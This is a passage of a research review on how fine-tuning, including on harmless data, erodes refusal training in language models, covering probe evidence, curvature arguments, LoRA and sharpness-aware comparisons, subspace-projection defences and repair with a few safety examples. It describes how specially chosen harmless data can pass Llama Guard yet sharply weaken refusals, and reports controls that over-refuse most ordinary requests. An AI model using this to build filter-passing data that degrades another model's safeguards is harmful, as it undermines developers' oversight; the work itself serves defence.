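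At the end of the request, the probes still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last formatting token, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Models whose harmful compliance rose more tended to retain less separation (rank correlation −0.87). The information that a request was harmful was still present in the models, but it was weaker at the point where they began to answer. However, probes only show that the information is present, so these results don't establish that the models use it.

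The same measurements suggest that the failure isn't confined to the final layers. Models with weakened refusals began to differ from the rest between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point. "Disrupted routing" is therefore a good description of the failure, but the disruption often starts well before the output.

### Whether alignment is sharp or flat

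Springer and colleagues say that alignment lies in directions of sharp curvature, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the model flatter. Both can be true, because the first claim concerns how curvature is distributed across directions and the second concerns its overall size. For example, if safety training reduced the eigenvalues from 100, 10 and 10 to 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the model would be a hundred times flatter, but the top direction would still hold 83% of the curvature.

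Guo and colleagues found that, in the model without extra safety training, the top directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusals by about two orders of magnitude in most layers.

The version with about 10,000 extra safety examples started out flatter, but its attack success rate still rose from 0% to 59.6%. As with image classifiers, low curvature can simply mean that the model is confident, and a local measurement doesn't show what happens after a large update. Low curvature also makes the fourth-power bound less useful. When the eigenvalues are very small, so is the guaranteed damage, and the bound can hold while greatly underestimating the actual damage.

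### Harmless data with an unusually large effect

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a dataset can pass a content filter and still damage a model's safety much more than ordinary harmless data does. It studied harmless requests that the aligned model was inclined to refuse, paired with normal, helpful answers. Learning to answer these requests can teach the model to refuse less in general, including when a request is harmful.

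The table gives average harmfulness scores from 1 to 5 on one set of harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Specially constructed harmless data | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Llama Guard flagged none of the constructed examples. Mixing in ordinary harmless data reduced the damage in some runs but didn't reliably restore refusals.

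The size of the effect depends on the measure. In the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of answers to harmful requests contained no standard refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.82. Many of those answers were evidently neither refusals nor very harmful.

This result gives the gradient-conflict explanation a behavioural interpretation, in which an example is risky if it trains the model to answer where it would have refused, even if the request and answer are both harmless. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried to confirm this by replacing the helpful answers with refusals. Harmful compliance disappeared, but the models also refused between 66.5% and 100% of ordinary requests, so the control couldn't isolate the cause.

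Developers can run the aligned model on their training requests and look at any that it refuses. A high refusal rate is a reason to test the finished model more carefully, but it doesn't reliably predict damage, because some datasets with high initial refusal rates did little.

Ordinary data had almost no effect in this study, which is hard to reconcile with other results. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, with LoRA on ordinary instruction data, and its harmful compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. They used twice the learning rate, larger LoRA matrices and the original Alpaca dataset instead of a cleaned version. Any of these differences could matter, so either result might not hold under a different training setup.

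### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA and with sharpness-aware training, which applies the idea of adversarial weight perturbation to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The table gives attack success rates, and "extra safety" marks the versions that had about 10,000 extra safety examples.

| Starting model | Alpaca examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sharpness-aware training |
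|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 75.4% | 2.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 71.2% | 44.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety | 100 | 59.6% | 11.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety | 5,000 | 67.6% | 31.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 63.6% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 57.9% | 9.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra safety | 100 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra safety | 5,000 | 57.6% | 16.7% | 34.2% |

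LoRA protected against attacks better than full fine-tuning in every row and preserved far more general ability. After 5,000 examples, the original Llama model scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA and 28.0% with full fine-tuning, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. But LoRA's protection weakened with more data, and a 44.8% attack success rate is still a serious failure.

The comparison doesn't show how much protection comes from LoRA itself, because the methods used different learning rates and batch sizes, and a model that learns less from its new data may also forget less. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend tuning each method for performance on the intended task and then comparing safety. In Springer and colleagues' tests, LoRA was sometimes slightly worse than full fine-tuning. On 100 maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached a harmfulness score of 3.63 with LoRA and 3.42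 with full fine-tuning.

Sharpness-aware training helped Qwen much more than Llama after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and the benefit mostly shrank with 5,000. One likely reason for its limits is that it flattens the loss on the new data but does nothing directly to keep the refusal loss low.

### Keeping updates out of sensitive directions

If only a small subspace matters for refusals, a developer can try to preserve them by removing the part of each update that points into it. Springer and colleagues argue that this fails unless the developer keeps re-estimating the subspace, because the curvature of the loss steers training back into it.

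That argument needs a correction. If the developer projects *every* step with a fixed $P$, training follows $d\theta/dt = -(I-P)g$, and so

$$P(\theta(t)-\theta^*) = 0$$

at all times. Curvature in the fine-tuning loss can't push the parameters into the original subspace, because the projection removes that push too. The danger is that the sensitive directions themselves change as the model moves. In the curved-valley example, holding $v$ at zero causes damage of $\tfrac12\lambda c^2t^4$. With $c = a/2$, ordinary training would have followed the valley floor and avoided damage of that order. A fixed projection is therefore safest for small updates, and a developer making a long one should estimate the subspace again along the way.

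SafeLoRA, published by Hsu and colleagues in 2024, uses a different subspace and is applied only after training. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it uses the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned predecessor as the safety subspace. If a LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection. The method needs both sets of weights, but no safety data or further training. SaLoRA is instead designed to preserve the model's internal responses to safety prompts. The original tests of the two methods used different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges, so their published scores don't show which works better.

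A defence against malicious fine-tuning data may not stop benign data from weakening refusals. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that blocks gradients from training examples whose internal states look harmful. The component is meant to let harmless examples through, including those that weaken refusals.

### Restoring refusals with a few safety examples

Restoring refusals after fine-tuning can be much easier than preventing their loss. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 Alpaca examples, then brought the attack success rate down to 0% by training them on 10 safety examples. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

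Without retraining, starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate of one Llama version from 59.6% to 2.1%, but that of another only from 85.7% to 34.9%. These results fit the evidence that the models still recognise harmful requests. The phrase is a useful diagnostic but not a practical remedy, because answers to harmless requests would also start with a refusal.

The repair had little effect on most tests of general ability, but in the fully fine-tuned Qwen model with about 10,000 extra safety examples, accuracy on yes/no reading questions fell from 78.6% to 65.5%. The corresponding Llama model lost 10.6 points.

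An attack success rate of 0% doesn't prove that the repaired model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The controls in the study by Wang, Hu and colleagues also reached 0%, by refusing most or all ordinary requests. Guo and colleagues checked general ability with multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which can miss excessive refusal. A developer should also test a repaired model on ordinary open-ended requests, and run optimised attacks if resistance to them matters.

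*LSSF* (2026) cites evidence that adding safety examples has only a limited effect when the fine-tuning data contain harmful material, and proposes adding a low-rank safety component back to the fine-tuned weights instead. The quick recovery that Guo and colleagues found is good evidence that safety examples can repair a model after benign fine-tuning, but it doesn't cover data that a developer hasn't screened.
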